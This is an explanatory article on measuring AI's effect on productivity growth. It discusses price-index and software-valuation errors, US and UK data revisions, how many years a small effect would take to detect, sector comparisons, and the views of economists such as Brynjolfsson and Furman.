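Statisticians estimate real output by adding up what buyers paid and removing price changes. Errors in this process can hide AI's effect on growth only if they get larger as AI spreads. If the method understated growth by half a percentage point both before and after ChatGPT, the statistics would still show an increase in growth caused by AI.

Price indexes can distort productivity statistics because they can miss changes in quality. Suppose an accountant still charges $1,000 for a tax return after adopting AI, but the new returns contain fewer mistakes and are worth $1,050 to customers. Real output has risen by 5%, but if the price index records no change, measured output stays the same. Missed improvements therefore make productivity growth look too low. If a bank replaces helpful staff with a bad chatbot and charges the same fees, productivity growth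 looks too high instead.

This error matters less when the customer is another business. If a manufacturer buys the better tax advice, statisticians undercount both the accountant's output and the manufacturer's inputs. The accountant looks less productive than they are and the manufacturer looks more productive than it is, but the two errors cancel in GDP.

Free services mostly make output look too low. If a student stops paying a tutor $40 and learns just as much from a free chatbot, recorded household spending falls by $40. The hours the AI company's staff spend on the chatbot still count as labour. A free chatbot used at work distorts measured output less, because the employer sells what it helps to produce.

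Bundled services cause a similar error. When a software company adds an AI assistant to a home subscription without raising the price, customers get more for their money, and the price index should fall. If it stays the same, measured real consumption is too low. If the company raises the price and statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they again miss the improvement.

Software that a firm writes for itself has no sale price, so statisticians value it by what it cost to make, mainly developers' pay. If ten developers who cost $1.5 million a year use AI to build 30% more software, its recorded value is still $1.5 million, which understates output. If in-house software were 1% of GDP, a missed 30% increase would be worth 0.3% of GDP. The missed software is also one form of the unrecorded intangible capital behind the J-curve.

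The same rule can make output appear to fall. When a firm cancels a $500,000 licence and builds an equivalent program for $50,000, recorded software spending drops by $450,000, though the firm can do as much as before.

Imports of AI services can make the buying country's measured productivity too high if statisticians miss them. Suppose a British firm sells £10 million of goods, buys £4 million of British inputs and pays an American AI company £100,000. Its value added is £5.9 million. If statisticians miss the AI subscription, they record £6 million, which is 1.7% too much. The American figures have the opposite error, because they leave out an export. Most firms spend far less than this on AI, so the effect on national figures should be much smaller.

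Revisions can go in either direction, but recent ones in the US have mostly raised productivity growth. Newsroom America lists first estimates of annualized growth of 1.4% for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% for the third. Reuters now gives revised figures of 2.1% and 4.9%. Earlier in 2026, the BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing output, which raised average productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

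The British revision was larger. In September 2026 the ONS published a new method for estimating hours worked, which assumes that people take all the holiday they are entitled to. Estimated output barely changed, but estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 rose from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. This 0.6-point increase is three times the boost that the OBR expects from AI. Growth in output per worker rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% a year, so output per worker is the safer British measure for now.

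### A few tenths of a point against normal swings

Productivity growth varies a lot even without AI. In the US it more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, from an annual rate of 2.1% to 4.9%. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes much of this noise, but Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* shows even that measure rising from 1.5% to 1.9% between the second and third quarters of 2025.

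A rough calculation shows how long an AI effect would take to stand out. Suppose growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by one percentage point (the standard deviation), and AI raises the average by d points. The number of years needed for an even chance of a statistically significant result is about

n = (1.96 ÷ d)²

| Extra growth from AI | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points a year | 780 |
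| 0.2 points | 96 |
| 0.5 points | 15 |
| 1 point | 4 |

This is optimistic because it assumes that economists know the earlier average exactly and that nothing else changes it. Economists could use national growth figures to confirm or refute the most ambitious forecasts within a few years, but they will never be able to use them to distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from no effect.

Comparing industries is more promising, since AI should raise productivity first where firms make it or use it most. The OBR tried this with British data on output per worker:

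| Sector | Growth a year, 2016–2019 | Growth a year, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 5.6% | 7.6% | +2.0 |
| Professional, scientific and technical | 1.1% | 3.7% | +2.6 |
| Finance and insurance | 2.5% | 0.3% | −2.2 |
| Accommodation and food | 1.1% | 3.2% | +2.1 |
| Wholesale and retail | 1.2% | 2.4% | +1.2 |

Something other than AI must be affecting productivity growth in several industries. Growth sped up in technology and professional services, as we would expect if AI were helping, but it sped up just as much in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably changed little so far. It slowed in finance, where much of the work is analysis and writing. The latest period is also less than two years long, and the OBR warns that sector figures can be highly volatile over such short periods.

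### Do recent American figures already show AI?

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks national productivity statistics do show AI's effect. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, and argued that the country was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. He based this partly on the economy growing fast while adding few jobs. Forecasters then expected GDP to have grown at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure that Brown charts is now 0.2%. The BLS's lower estimates of hours worked, however, support his argument.

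Hazan cites two other results that could point to AI. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed estimated that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American productivity rose about 1.9 percentage points above its pre-pandemic trend. Bontadini and colleagues attributed half of productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI capital. But the St. Louis Fed's estimate doesn't show what caused the rise. Bontadini and colleagues counted ordinary software along with AI, and more than half of the 2017–2024 period came before ChatGPT.

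Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a middle position. He estimates that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He puts average growth over that period at 2.1% a year, which adds up to about four points more than the earlier rate of 1.5% would have produced. AI would then explain roughly an eighth of that extra growth.

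Furman still expects AI to help lift growth to around 2.5% a year. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to gain from AI, most have yet to use it on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. If productivity rose 8% in a tenth of the economy, fell 3% in another tenth and stayed the same in the rest, national productivity would rise by 0.5%.

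In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful. They conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI. The timing supports them. Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and hardly any firm had reorganised its work around it, so AI can't have started the faster growth, though it could have sustained it. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

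Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told 冯 that total factor productivity (TFP) did not drive productivity growth in 2024 or 2025, and that TFP was falling in 2026 on the figures available in July. His result depends heavily on how he measured capital. If capital's share of income is 0.3, capital per worker would have to grow by about 7% a year to explain productivity growth of 2.1% by itself. Growth in 2026 has also turned out faster than it looked when he spoke.

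Weak hiring could be either a result of higher productivity or a cause of it. American employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, so employment grew at an annual rate of only about 0.5%, while GDP grew at 4.3%. Reuters suggests that higher productivity could explain the weak hiring, because firms that produce more per hour need fewer new staff. But when sales rise and managers put off recruiting because they doubt the boom will last, existing staff have to handle the extra work, which raises output per hour for a while.

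If managers are only delaying hiring, productivity growth should weaken once they start recruiting again. If AI is doing the extra work, output per hour should stay high, and it should rise most in the industries that use AI most.
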